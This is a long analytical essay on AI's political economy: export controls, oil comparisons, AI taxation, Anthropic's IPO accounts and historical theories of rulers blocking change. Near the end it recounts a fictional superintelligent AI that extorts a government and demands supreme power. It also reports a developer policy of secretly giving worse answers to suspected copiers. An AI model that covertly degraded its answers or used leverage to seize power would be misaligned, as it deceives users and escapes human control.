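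Defenders are at a disadvantage only if attackers have models that the defenders cannot get. An open-weight model is available to both sides, so it gives neither an advantage by itself. In a British and American government test, the open-weight model Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times. A country limited to K3 could therefore be badly outmatched by an attacker with a stolen or fraudulently opened account for a closed model.

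But Woodward and Rogoyski also accept that much defensive work does not need a frontier model and that most successful attacks exploit basic failings, such as outdated software. A country with little money would probably gain more from fixing those first.

A government would need stored copies of open-weight models, and enough chips to run them, to use them as the fallback that Woodward and Rogoyski recommend. They estimate this would cost tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars, far less than training frontier models. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts, while a frontier training cluster draws 130 to 180 megawatts. A country can run useful models on a machine the size of Isambard-AI, but it cannot keep up with the frontier. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore also want governments to negotiate for published criteria and advance warning before the United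 States restricts access again.

### How long control of an input lasts

Two earlier American controls failed in different ways. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of strong encryption, but the knowledge spread through academic papers and free software, and by 2000 the government had lifted most of the restrictions. The United States kept control of its GPS satellites, but the possibility of being denied the service led Europe, Russia and China to spend tens of billions of dollars on their own systems. Open-weight models resemble encryption because anyone can copy them. Chips are more like satellites, since rivals can replace them only slowly and at great expense.

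China's control of minerals depends more on factories than on geology. Akimitsu calculated the index separately for reserves in the ground, mining and refining:

| Mineral | Reserves | Mining | Refining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | 745 | 1,206 | 2,584 |
| Graphite | 1,833 | 6,114 | 8,649 |
| Cobalt | 2,815 | 5,562 | 6,241 |
| Rare earths | 3,394 | 5,054 | 8,100 |

China has only 1.3% of the world's cobalt reserves but refines 79% of the world's cobalt. Other countries could build refineries, but private companies may not risk it if established Chinese competitors can undercut them. Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan stopped producing gallium when cheaper Chinese supplies appeared. Akimitsu suggests that governments guarantee new producers a minimum price.

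Gallium would be one of the easier minerals to replace, because aluminium and zinc producers could recover it from material they already process. One assessment puts that potential supply at five times current production. Rare earths are harder to replace, because magnets made without them have only about a tenth of the strength of the best ones, and new mines and refineries take years to open.

Governments can stockpile minerals in the meantime, but stockpiled chips soon become outdated. If a country stored as much computing power as the leader has today, and the leader's computing power doubled every year, the stockpile would equal an eighth of what the leader had after three years. Smuggling provides newer chips, but CNA's sources described only small quantities arriving through intermediaries, and the high prices suggest that supply falls far short of demand.

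No state controls the whole chip supply chain. The United States needs Dutch lithography machines, Taiwanese factories and minerals refined in China. American law covers many advanced chips made abroad, but it is much easier to enforce when the countries that make and buy those chips cooperate. A bloc of the United States and its allies, like the one Davidson imagines, would therefore have far more control than the United States alone. China can also retaliate, and its commerce ministry promised unspecified countermeasures to the November rule.

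American control over chips would clearly be weakening if Chinese developers began training most of their best models on Chinese chips and the price of Nvidia servers in China fell. A fall in price alone would not be enough evidence, because the price would also fall if the Chinese government let in the chips waiting in Hong Kong. In October 2026 the price was about three times what it had been a year earlier.

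## How AI capability differs from oil and other taxable resources

AI income can free a ruler from depending on citizens, as oil income sometimes has, only if somebody earns a large rent from AI and the state can collect it. Neither is certain when rivals can reproduce a model within months.

Drago and Laine argue in The Intelligence Curse that AGI would resemble coal or oil more than the plough or the steam engine, because it takes immense capital to develop and a few companies and states are likely to control it. They add that AGI, unlike oil, cannot run out.

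### Oil, models and chips compared

| | Oil | A trained model | Chips and data centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual owner | The state | A private company | Private companies |
| Fixed in place? | Yes, until someone pumps it out | No | Buildings yes, chips no |
| Does it run out? | Yes | No | No, but chips need replacing |
| Does one person's use leave less for others? | Yes | No | Yes |
| How fast does it lose value? | Slowly, while in the ground | Within months | Within a few years |
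| Whose cooperation does it need? | A small workforce and foreign buyers | Researchers, chip suppliers and customers | Chipmakers, builders and power companies |
| How can a state collect a share? | Drilling fees, a share of each barrel, taxes on profit | Taxes on profit or sales | Taxes on property, electricity or profit |

In most oil states, the government owned the oil before anyone drilled for it and could set the terms for drilling. No government owns Claude or GPT in this way. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed to sell shares, the company's seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust with no financial interest in the company can choose most of the board. A government that wants income from Anthropic has to tax it, buy a stake in it or seize it.

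An oil company that dislikes a tax can leave, but the oil stays. An AI developer can serve the same customers from a data centre in another country and register the rights to its model in a third. The United States can make this harder than most countries can, because a developer might need American permission to take the best chips abroad.

A country's income from AI can run out, even though AI itself does not. A state that stops pumping oil for a year still has the oil, but if an AI developer stops training for a year, its rivals will probably catch up. So a ruler who lived on AI income would have his own reason to worry about the future, but that might not help his citizens. A ruler who fears the end of oil can train his people for other work, but if AI has replaced most workers, he would gain more from buying chips than from training people.

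Oil states that took over foreign companies' operations in the 1970s could hire engineers and keep pumping. A government that seized an AI developer would get the weights and the data centres, but the researchers might resign and the customers might leave. Anthropic earned about a quarter of its revenue from five customers in the first nine months of 2026 (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026, *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement*). Many of its customers can cancel at any time. AI that did its own research would make the researchers less important, but a state that wanted to rely on AI exports for income would still need buyers.

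### When a lead produces a rent

A simple model shows how long a lead has to last before there is anything to tax:

taxable rent = monthly margin × months of lead − training cost

Suppose a developer spends $2 billion training a model. For as long as the model is the best, customers pay $0.5 billion a month more than it costs to run it for them. Once a rival catches up, competition pushes the price down to the running cost and this monthly margin disappears.

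| Months of lead | Total margin | Rent after training cost |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | $1.5 billion | −$0.5 billion |
| 4 | $2 billion | 0 |
| 10 | $5 billion | $3 billion |
| 12 | $6 billion | $4 billion |

Most measurements put open-weight models between three and ten months behind the frontier. In this example, the developer would lose $500 million with a three-month lead and earn $3 billion with a ten-month lead. Dividing the training cost by the monthly margin gives the lead needed to break even, which is four months here. If the next model costs $4 billion and the margin stays the same, the developer would need eight months.

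The model is too pessimistic about keeping customers, many of whom stay with their supplier after a rival has caught up. But it is too optimistic about costs, because developers also have to pay for failed training runs and for years of research before the successful ones.

Oil rents last much longer than rents from AI capability. The oil price has to cover the costs of the most expensive fields the world still needs, and nobody can copy an oilfield, so a country whose oil is cheap to extract can earn a rent for decades.

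### Where the gain goes when rivals catch up

The benefits of AI remain even when the developer's rent disappears. Suppose a company would pay up to $100 to have a task done, and the computing costs $10. A monopolist that charges $90 keeps $80, and the customer is $10 better off. If several developers have equally good models, the price falls to $10 and the customer gains $90.

Now suppose there are too few chips for all the tasks people want done. Developers bid against each other for computing power until its price rises from $10 to, say, $60. The customer's gain falls by $50, to $40, and the owners of the chips receive that $50. If manufacturers can make more chips, the price will fall again, unless electricity or suitable land runs short. In that case the owners of power stations and building sites can raise their prices instead.

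Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, similarly distinguishes abundant digital goods, which can be nearly free however useful they are, from energy, land, minerals and computing equipment, which may stay scarce. Drago and Laine also expect landlords and energy companies to do better than ever.

These scarce inputs are a more promising source of revenue for a state than the models. Land is the closest to oil, because its owner can't move it to avoid a tax. Data centres are also hard to move, but a company that expects high taxes can build the next one elsewhere. Chips lose their value quickly, so their owners need to earn back the purchase price within a few years. Much of what looks like rent on chips is therefore the cost of replacing them.

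The state that collects this income may also not be the one with the best AI company. An American model could run in the Gulf on chips from Taiwan, and all three places would then have something to tax.

### What developers actually earn

Anthropic had to publish its accounts before selling shares in November 2026. US rules require the annual accounts in such a filing to be audited, but Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that the figures for 2026 are unaudited. The annual figures below come from Financial Express's *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*. The figures for the first quarter of 2026 are the half-year totals minus the second-quarter figures.

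| Period | Revenue | Operating profit or loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $0.04 billion | −$0.55 billion |
| 2024 | $0.39 billion | −$2.98 billion |
| 2025 | $4.59 billion | −$8.06 billion |
| January to March 2026 (unaudited) | $4.73 billion | −$1.67 billion |
| April to June 2026 (unaudited) | $11.56 billion | +$0.97 billion |
| July to September 2026 (unaudited) | $16.96 billion | −$0.57 billion |

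The company also reported a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026, but this is a poor measure of how its business performed. About $94 billion of it was an accounting charge, recorded because Anthropic's rising value made its investors' convertible notes (loans they can exchange for shares) worth more, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026).

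Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* comes closest to giving real numbers for the rent model, although some are its own estimates. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic kept about 85% of its revenue after the cost of running Claude for customers, and 66% after also subtracting marketing and payments to resellers. That left about $10.7 billion, or $1.8 billion a month, which was less than the roughly $11.4 billion it spent on everything else, mostly research and training.

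Anthropic may earn a rent that these accounts do not show. Much of its research spending in 2026 was for models it had not yet sold, while the models it was selling had cost much less to develop. A year earlier, it had spent about $1.2 billion in six months on computing for training, research and internal use. If the models on sale in early 2026 had cost a similar amount, they were extremely profitable. But Anthropic could collect that profit only by spending less on new models, and its rivals would then overtake it. It therefore earns a rent only if it can eventually cut this spending without losing its customers.

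A company with such close rivals kept 85% of its revenue after running costs, although the model above predicts that competition would remove this margin. A likely explanation is that developers were short of chips, since a company already selling everything it can produce has no reason to cut prices. Anthropic says customers have consistently wanted more than it had the computing power to supply.

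If so, part of Anthropic's margin came from arranging computing power in advance at good prices. When it needed more at short notice in the third quarter, it spent $5 billion on short-term computing, which it said cost significantly more than computing under its long contracts. This was the main reason it returned to a loss. Price cuts and discounts also took about $600 million off revenue between the second and third quarters (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). So Anthropic was giving up some of its gain to customers and some to chip owners, roughly as one would expect of a developer whose rivals are close behind.

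OpenAI has not published its accounts, but *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, cites a leaked audited statement for 2025 that the journalist Ed Zitron reported and the Financial Times verified. According to the statement, OpenAI had revenue of $13.1 billion and costs of $34 billion, for an operating loss of $20.9 billion. Nearly half of the costs were payments to Microsoft, its largest supplier of computing power. Microsoft had its own costs, so not all of those payments were economic rent, but a government seeking to tax AI income in 2025 would have found more of it at Microsoft than at OpenAI.

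Future profits are very uncertain. By November, Anthropic had committed to spending $900.9 billion, nearly all on computing, with some payments running until 2045. It owes $70.7 billion of this by September 2027. At October's rate, its revenue would be $81 billion a year, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share*, so those payments would take nearly nine tenths of a year's revenue. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* estimates that the company's annual revenue has to grow to hundreds of billions of dollars to pay for its commitments. Anthropic can cancel some of them, such as a lease from SpaceX that it can end from 2027 with 90 days' notice. A state that relied on taxing Anthropic's profit would share the risk that revenue doesn't grow enough to cover the rest.

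### Taxing profits

A tax on company profits is the obvious way to collect AI income, since governments already have one. It also discourages training less than a tax on sales, because the developer can deduct its costs. Suppose the developer in the example above has a six-month lead and earns a margin of $3 billion, which leaves a rent of $1 billion after the $2 billion training cost. If the state takes half of the rent, it collects $500 million and the model is still worth training. If it takes half of the margin instead, the developer keeps $1.5 billion, which is less than it spent on training. A developer that foresaw this would not train the model, and the state would collect nothing.

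But a developer can avoid a profit tax by moving the profit abroad. A model is an intangible asset, so its American owner can transfer the rights to an affiliate in a low-tax country and pay to use them. If the American company earns $4 billion and pays the affiliate $3 billion, it reports a profit of only $1 billion at home. It can also borrow from the affiliate and deduct the interest. An oil company can try the same methods, but it cannot move the oilfield to a low-tax country.

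Syed, Akarma and colleagues (2026) note in *Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots* that companies can also reduce the tax by deducting the falling value of their equipment and software from their profits, often faster than it really falls. Past losses can delay the tax too, since American companies can deduct them from most of a later year's profit. Anthropic's operating losses from 2023 to September 2026 total about $12.9 billion, although losses for tax purposes may differ from those in the published accounts.

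A profit tax also does little for countries without a developer, which could lose the taxes on wages while the profit went abroad.

### Taxing tokens and computation

Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose a token tax to deal with this problem. A developer that bills a customer for tokens would pay a percentage of the bill to the government of the customer's country. With a 10% tax, a $1,000 bill in Greece would bring the Greek government $100. The developer could not avoid the tax by moving its headquarters or data centres.

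A developer could still lie about the number of tokens. The same text can be split into different numbers of tokens, and a model may produce thousands more while reasoning, which outsiders never see. A developer might also charge for an expensive model while secretly using a cheap one. Irwin and colleagues would therefore have cloud companies check developers' figures in up to three stages. The cloud company would first try to verify the token count without looking inside the model. If that failed, it would charge a standard amount for that type of model, an idea borrowed from Norway's oil taxes. As a last resort, the developer would have to let auditors examine how the model produced its answers. Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has solved the technical problems of the first two stages, so at present the tax would depend on these audits.

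The cloud companies would also have conflicts of interest as auditors, and Google would have to audit itself. Amazon and Google both invest in Anthropic, sell it computing power, resell its models and compete with it, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*.

A customer can avoid the tax entirely by running an open-weight model on its own chips, because it then buys no tokens. Irwin and colleagues suggest creating an international register of advanced chips and building monitoring into the hardware. These measures would work better for large data centres than for small models that run on an ordinary computer.

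A more serious weakness is that the proposal exempts sales to businesses. Irwin and colleagues want to tax only final consumption, to avoid discouraging companies from investing in AI. But much of Anthropic's growth comes from businesses that use Claude to write software and do office work. The tax would therefore miss much of the activity that reduces revenue from taxes on wages, such as a company replacing its clerks with Claude.

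A percentage tax would also shrink as AI got cheaper. If the price of a task fell from $90 to $10, a 10% tax on it would fall from $9 to $1. Irwin and colleagues propose a token tax of this kind, set as a percentage of the bill. They argue that a token tax is more stable than a tax on computation, since a developer that halved the computation behind an answer would still produce the same number of tokens. That would keep a fixed charge per token stable, but a percentage tax would fall if competition made the developer pass its savings on to customers.

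A tax on computation would be easier to enforce because large numbers of chips are hard to hide. A company could reduce its bill legitimately by using more efficient models, or avoid the tax by using chips in a country without one. Irwin and colleagues are open to combining the two taxes.

The United States might also stop other countries from taxing its developers. When European countries introduced taxes on digital services, which fell mainly on American companies, the United States threatened them with tariffs. Irwin and colleagues think a large bloc such as the European Union could resist this pressure better than a single country.

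### Taxing spending instead of work

Korinek and the economist Lee Lockwood set out a broader framework, which the Brookings Institution published in January 2026. They start from the limit on what a state can raise from work. According to Irwin and colleagues' summary, the highest possible revenue from taxes on labour, as a share of total output, is:

(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is the share of income that goes to owners of capital, and ε measures how much taxable earnings respond to the tax. If ε is 1 and capital receives 40% of income, the state can raise at most 37.5% of output from labour (0.6 / 1.6). If capital receives 90%, the maximum falls to about 9% (0.1 / 1.1).

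Korinek and Lockwood distinguish two stages. In the first, people earn much less from work but still account for most consumption, so the state should tax what they buy. In the second, AGI replaces human labour entirely and consumes much of what the economy produces. Taxing human consumption would then miss a large part of the economy, and the state would have to decide how much of the income from AI capital to take each year.

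A general consumption tax has an advantage over a token tax when competition makes AI cheap. Customers who save $80 on an AI service will spend at least some of it on something else, and the state can tax that. Whether a company rents its AI or runs its own also matters much less, because the tax applies to the finished product. People could avoid the tax by spending their money abroad or leaving it invested. The very rich can do this most easily, so if AI made a few people very rich, much of their income might go untaxed for years.

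A state funded by consumption taxes would also depend on its people as consumers, but most of their money would have to come from sources other than wages. If it came from the state, this dependence might do little to protect them, because the taxes would only return part of what the state had paid out.

### Taxing automation and owning shares

Syed and colleagues propose a levy on the value that AI and robots add to a company's output. The rate would rise if the company replaced workers or had little competition, and fall if it trained its staff or created new kinds of jobs. Nobody has tried this, and the tax office would have to work out how much of a product's value came from the software and how much from the people using it. Companies would have every reason to say their AI helps workers rather than replaces them. A new company that started with AI and no staff would have no workers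 to replace.

They also want companies that receive large public research grants, computing power or government contracts to give 1% to 5% of their equity to a public fund, which would pay dividends to citizens. Shares in the parent company have an important advantage over a profit tax because their value reflects profits made anywhere in the world. A company could avoid giving up shares by refusing public support, which would be easy for one that can raise $81 billion from investors. It could also move its most valuable business into a separate company in which the fund had no shares.

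A government could buy shares in an AI company, as anyone now can in Anthropic, but the price already includes the profits that investors expect. Prothom Alo's *Anthropic valued at $1.5 trillion as IPO raises record $81 billion* puts the company's value at about $1.5 trillion at the offering price, counting staff share options. A state that paid this price would get a share of the rent only if AI turned out to be more profitable than investors expected. To do better, it would have to buy before others saw the potential, ask for shares in return for something the company needed, or take them by law.

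Shares also don't guarantee an income. Anthropic does not expect to pay dividends in the foreseeable future, according to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing*, so a public fund would have to sell some of its shares to pay citizens anything. The company plans to give 5% of its shares, worth roughly $75 billion at the offering price, to a public benefit fund of its own, but this would not provide income for the state. Since the founders hold 50.1% of the general votes, a minority stake would also give a government very little control.

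### When the comparison with oil holds

AI income would resemble oil income if one developer kept a long lead, the state owned or commanded that developer, and wages had shrunk to a small part of the economy. The comparison is much weaker if any of these conditions is missing.

Without a long lead, the developer has little rent for the state to take, even if the state owns the whole company. In the example above, a government that nationalised a developer with a four-month lead would get an expensive research programme and no income. It might still earn income further up the supply chain by owning scarce land, power stations or data centres. This could suit a country like the United Arab Emirates, which already has money and energy, as long as the United States keeps letting it get the chips.

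If a private developer leads in AI, it gets most of the rent, and the ruler has to keep its owners reasonably happy, which gives ordinary citizens no particular protection.

If people still earn most of their income from work, a state that collects large rents from AI would be more like Norway, which still benefits from educating its people.

No country is close to meeting all three conditions. The United States leads by only months, and its government does not own the country's AI developers. The federal government collects about $5 trillion a year, so even if it took everything Anthropic's customers were paying in October, its income would rise by less than 2%. China's government has more power over its companies, but those companies are behind. In both countries, most people still live on what they earn from work.

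## Whether control by one actor blocks institutional change: theory and history

Whoever collects a large income from AI will probably want to keep the rules that let them collect it. Economists have studied this problem in the growth of European trade across the Atlantic after 1500 and in the spread of factories and railways in the nineteenth century. Both times, new wealth threatened the people in power, and only some of them managed to prevent political change.

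### Who gained from Atlantic trade

Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson (2005), in *The Rise of Europe*, argue that trade with the Americas, Africa and Asia led to limits on royal power in England and the Netherlands because it enriched merchants whom the king did not control. In Portugal and Spain, the crown and its allies took most of the early profit, so no other group became rich enough to challenge them.

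Portugal's navy doubled as its merchant fleet, and all spices from the East had to go through a royal office in Lisbon. A similar office in Seville ran Spain's trade with its colonies. English kings also tried to raise money by granting trading monopolies, but Parliament blocked many of these attempts, and individuals and small partnerships conducted most of the country's trade. France was in between. Some of its Protestant merchants grew rich early on, but the crown defeated them and then kept much of the overseas trade for itself.

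English profits from the Atlantic were small compared with the whole economy, but large compared with the cost of an army. They averaged perhaps £200,000 a year between 1601 and 1650, in 1600 prices. A soldier cost about £20 a year, so one year's profits could pay 10,000 soldiers, and the armies of the English Civil War had only 10,000 to 20,000 men.

Many of the people who made these profits used them to fight the crown. The Earl of Warwick earned at least £50,000 in one year from privateering (licensed attacks on enemy ships) and later used his fortune and naval experience against Charles I. In 1688, merchants gave perhaps £800,000 to William of Orange, whose invasion helped Parliament replace James II. James I had noticed the danger decades earlier. When the Virginia Company was electing a treasurer, he told it to "Choose the devil if you will, but not Sir Edwin Sandys", who was a leader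 of the opposition in Parliament.

Dutch merchants paid for a war of independence against their Habsburg rulers. The province of Holland contributed 960,000 guilders to the war in 1579 and five million in 1599. By 1629 the Dutch could field 77,000 men, 50 percent more than the Spanish army of Flanders.

These victories did not bring democracy. Acemoglu and colleagues describe the new systems as oligarchies, which protected wealthy merchants and landowners, including slave traders. Parliament used its new power to reserve trade with the colonies for British ships. So a ruler can lose control to a somewhat larger group that treats everyone else no better.

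### How strong is the evidence?

Few reliable income figures exist for this period, so Acemoglu and colleagues mainly use the share of people living in towns, which tends to rise with income. They score the limits on each ruler's power from 1 (no regular limits) to 7 (other bodies have at least as much authority as the ruler). They compare five "Atlantic traders" (Britain, France, the Netherlands, Portugal and Spain) with the rest of Europe.

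| | Atlantic traders | Rest of Western Europe | Eastern Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share living in towns, 1500 | 10.1% | 11.4% | 4.0% |
| Share living in towns, 1800 | 19.8% | 16.9% | 7.0% |
| Limits on the ruler, 1500 | 1.75 | 1.99 | 1.46 |
| Limits on the ruler, 1800 | 4.00 | 1.90 | 1.00 |

Towns grew faster in the trading countries, and limits on rulers tightened there while loosening slightly elsewhere. To test whether these countries took up trade because they were going to grow anyway, Acemoglu and colleagues also compared countries by the length of their Atlantic coastline relative to their area, which people could not choose, and got similar results. The trading countries had also not been growing faster before 1500. After 1500, Mediterranean ports grew no faster than inland cities, so being a port does not by itself explain the faster growth.

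Before 1800, Western Europe's trade in goods with the rest of the world was less than 4% of its output, which seems too small to have had such a large effect directly. This is one reason Acemoglu and colleagues think much of the effect came through politics.

"The Rise of Europe" tests whether a country's earlier institutions changed the effect of Atlantic trade by multiplying three things: whether the country was an Atlantic trader, the logarithm of the total volume of Atlantic trade, and the country's average score for limits on its ruler in 1400 and 1500. The logarithm rose by 3.74 between 1500 and 1800, so trade grew about 42-fold. The estimated coefficient for the share of people living in towns is 0.021. The Netherlands started with a score of 3, so its share should have grown 15.7 percentage points more than that of a trading country that started at 1 (0.021 × (3 − 1) × 3.74 = 0.157).

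The same calculation for limits on rulers bears more directly on institutional change. The coefficient is 0.44, so a trading country that started at 3 on the seven-point scale should have gained about 3.3 points more than one that started at 1. Where the ruler started with no regular limits, the estimated effect of trade on those limits was practically zero.

These numbers are less precise than they look. Acemoglu and colleagues assigned the countries' scores for the years before 1800 themselves, mainly from one historical encyclopedia. Only five countries count as Atlantic traders, and the theory's two clear successes are Britain and the Netherlands, so anything else those two had in common could produce the same pattern. Religion, war, Roman heritage and distance from the equator do not explain the pattern, but nobody can rule out every alternative with so few cases. Without Britain, the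 estimated effect on towns is about half as large.

Political change was also slow. The average score of the trading countries was only 1.83 in 1700, two centuries after the Atlantic routes opened. Part of the later rise probably reflects the French Revolution, since France had by far the largest population of the five. If AI changes who holds power within a decade or two, reformers may not have time to build a coalition.

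Royal monopolies were partly a result of royal power as well as a cause of it, because kings could monopolise trade where parliaments were already too weak to stop them. If AI follows the same pattern, the strength of a country's courts and legislature before the new wealth arrives will matter at least as much as who builds the best model. Norway's experience with oil suggests the same. Acemoglu and colleagues do not discuss AI, so extending the pattern to AI goes beyond their evidence.

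### Companies with royal monopolies

The holder of a private monopoly can have a strong interest in protecting the ruler who granted it. England's East India Company had a royal monopoly on trade with Asia. In the 1680s, under Josiah Child, it supported James II and his claims that he could tax without Parliament's consent and grant trading monopolies. Merchants trying to break into the Asian trade supported the revolution against him.

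The East India Company had backed the losing side in the revolution, but it kept its monopoly. According to Acemoglu and colleagues, the revolution led to the end of every other monopoly charter. The company went on to rule much of India with its own army, and the British government did not take over its territories until 1858.

Many merchants who held royal monopolies still supported Parliament during the English Civil War, because Charles I's policies had alienated them too. In the Netherlands, wealthy merchants and officials had invested heavily in the Dutch East India Company. When Philip III of Spain offered the Dutch peace and independence in 1609 if they withdrew from the East and West Indies, their leaders could not accept, because too many influential people would have lost money.

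An AI developer's political loyalties might similarly depend on where its advantage comes from. A developer that relies on exclusive government contracts, or on rules that keep competitors out, has a reason to defend the officials who provide them. One that relies on its own models and many private customers can more easily oppose the government, as Anthropic did in its dispute with the Department of War.

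### Why a ruler may refuse to become richer

Some rulers have opposed economic growth even though it gives them more to tax. *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2002) explains this with the "political replacement effect". Rulers may block a change that would make the whole country richer if it would also make them more likely to lose power.

The economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron wrote that the government of Austria-Hungary came to see railways as "carriers of the dreaded revolution". Russia's rulers also opposed railways at first. Their fear of revolution was reasonable, because when Russia did industrialise, unrest in its cities eventually led to the revolution of 1905.

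Since the change would make the country richer, its supporters could in theory promise to pay the ruler for accepting it. But once he lost power, he could not make them keep paying, so he has little reason to trust the promise.

In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, a ruler decides whether to allow a change that multiplies the country's output by α. The citizens then find out how costly it would be to replace him, and decide whether to do it. If they do, the new ruler always allows the change. The existing ruler has an advantage over his challengers, which is μ if he allows the change and γμ if he blocks it. His chance of staying in power is then:

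if he allows the change: ½ + μ

if he blocks it: ½ + γμ − (α − 1)

Results below 0 count as 0, and results above 1 count as 1. Blocking has a cost of α − 1 because citizens also get the benefits of the change if they replace a ruler who blocked it.

Suppose α is 1.2, γ is 3, and staying in power is worth 100 to the ruler without the change and 120 with it.

| Ruler's advantage (μ) | Chance of staying if he allows it | Chance if he blocks it | Value of allowing it | Value of blocking it | Decision |
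|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 30% | 60 | 30 | Allows |
| 0.1 | 60% | 60% | 72 | 60 | Allows |
| 0.2 | 70% | 90% | 84 | 90 | Blocks |
| 0.5 | 100% | 100% | 120 | 100 | Allows |

A ruler with no advantage allows the change because the citizens would probably replace him if he blocked it. A completely secure ruler allows it because he can tax the extra output without risk. Only a ruler who is fairly secure now, but would be less secure afterwards, blocks it. In the table, he gives up the chance of an extra 20 to raise his chance of staying in power from 70% to 90%.

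Replacing a ruler who blocks change may not solve the problem for long. The new ruler allows the change when he takes over, but he then has his own advantage to protect and blocks the next one. In the basic version of the model, a country in this position progresses only when it changes rulers.

In a May 2002 revision of the paper, Acemoglu and Robinson add that a new technology may enrich rival groups, as Atlantic trade did in England. They write that countries can industrialise politically by two routes, either through strong competition for power, as in the United States, or under rulers who feel secure, as in Germany.

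The political replacement effect resembles Arrow's argument that monopolists have less reason to innovate. But Acemoglu and Robinson think that losing power matters more to rulers than losing money, because a group that keeps power can use it to take a share of the gains. They point out that British landowners, who kept their political power, supported industrialisation even though it reduced the value of their land.

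Nobody has measured μ, which weakens the theory. Acemoglu and Robinson infer that the landowning elites of Britain and Germany were secure and those of Russia and Austria-Hungary were not. Yet they acknowledge in a footnote that the revolutions of 1848 hit Germany as hard as Austria-Hungary, so an observer in 1850 could easily have put both countries in the same category. With three categories and a handful of countries, it is not hard to fit the theory to events in hindsight.

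### Income from power and threats from abroad

Rulers are more likely to block change if power also brings them an income that does not grow with the economy, such as rents from land or minerals. In the example above, a ruler with an advantage of 0.15 has a 65% chance of staying in power if he allows the change and a 75% chance if he blocks it. Allowing it is worth 0.65 × 120 = 78 to him and blocking it is worth 0.75 × 100 = 75, so he allows it. If power also brings him a fixed income of 100, allowing the change is worth 0.65 × 220 = 143 and blocking it 0.75 × 200 = 150, so he blocks it.

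If a government received AI income from a few data centres however the rest of the economy did, that income could have the same effect as the fixed 100. The government would then have a reason to resist reform even if it still collected plenty of tax from wages.

A foreign threat can have the opposite effect, because a country that falls behind in technology is easier to invade. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that this is why Russia's rulers became more willing to industrialise after losing the Crimean War, and Japan's after an American blockade. For the ruler in the third row of the table, blocking the change is worth 90 and allowing it is worth 84, so he blocks it. If blocking it left the country with a 30% chance of being conquered, blocking would be worth only 63 and he would allow the change.

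Competition between the United States and China gives both governments a reason to adopt AI quickly, but it does not necessarily make them accept new limits on their power. In 1640 Charles I recalled Parliament because he needed about £300,000 for a war against Scotland, and he had to deal with the people who could raise it. A government that needs AI for its defence has to deal with AI developers, who may want very different concessions from those voters want.

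### Where AI does not fit the model

Acemoglu and Robinson assume that a new technology never makes a ruler more secure. This was reasonable for factories and railways, which brought workers together in cities, but AI can help a government watch its people. Research cited in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) found that local governments in China bought facial-recognition technology after civil unrest and that it reduced the unrest. If AI makes rulers safer as well as richer, their model predicts that all rulers will adopt it.

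The model also represents both new technology and better institutions with one number, output, but a real government can adopt the technology and refuse the institutions. For example, it could use AI in its police force and tax offices while blocking a law that would let judges inspect those systems.

For the same reason, the result for completely secure rulers is only partly reassuring. Such a ruler allows changes that give him more to tax, such as new machines or reliable contracts, but has no reason to allow free elections unless they would also raise output. The Spanish crown, for example, took control of Atlantic trade rather than rejecting it, and its own power hardly changed. Someone with secure control of the most capable AI might likewise run a rich and inventive economy under political rules that nobody else could change.

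China's policy on open-weight models is hard to interpret in these terms. The Chinese government lets companies publish their best models, which a ruler who felt threatened by AI would be unlikely to do. The government may feel secure, or it may think that competing with the United States is worth the risk, and the theory allows for both explanations.

### Who is the yogurt?

Carvalho, an economist at Oxford, deals with AI directly. He begins with an episode of the animated series *Love, Death & Robots* in which a laboratory accident produces a superintelligent yogurt. The yogurt offers to solve America's problems in exchange for a hundred-year lease on Ohio, and threatens to take its knowledge to China if the government refuses. It then provides a plan for paying off the national debt within a year and warns that any change to the plan will ruin the economy. The government departs from the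 plan and the economy collapses, as the yogurt had expected all along. The yogurt then demands supreme power before it will rescue the economy.

Carvalho suggests that the yogurt, which most viewers would take to be an AI that escapes human control, could instead be the people who control AI. He deliberately describes a worst case and does not claim it is likely.

Carvalho's scenario starts with governments that badly need economic growth. The US federal debt was about 120% of annual output in early 2025, and the Treasury estimated the country's unfunded obligations over the next 75 years at $79.5 trillion. Carvalho expects such governments to see AI as a way out. He also expects them to fear falling behind China, and for both reasons to exempt AI companies from rules on land use, energy, privacy and intellectual property.

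The government then finances the companies, protects them from spies and limits competition among them. Investors might prefer to spread their money over many companies with useful but less advanced models, but a government mainly worried about China wants one model to be as capable as possible, so it backs only a few companies. Carvalho calls this partnership between the state and the companies the "AI complex". Its privileges would resemble those of the chartered companies, although he does not make that comparison.

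The AI complex could absorb much of the economy by buying suppliers and customers, and through what economists call hold-up. Suppose a company saves $5 million a year by replacing its staff with AI, and going back to human staff would cost $3 million. Once the staff have left, the AI supplier can raise its price by almost $8 million before switching back would save the company money. Hold-up works only if the company cannot get equally good AI elsewhere.

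The AI companies would then gain political power. They could lobby and advertise. As people lost their jobs, the government would collect less income tax and would have to agree with the companies on how much tax they paid, which would give the companies a say in how it spent the money. The companies could also refuse to serve people they disliked, or secretly give them worse answers. Anthropic briefly had a policy of secretly giving worse answers to suspected copiers, which suggests that a developer could do this.

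In this scenario, the old laws on competition, labour and the environment still apply to the old economy, but that economy becomes a smaller and smaller part of the whole. A government can therefore make its institutions much weaker by granting one exemption after another, without repealing those laws or having an open fight over the institutions.

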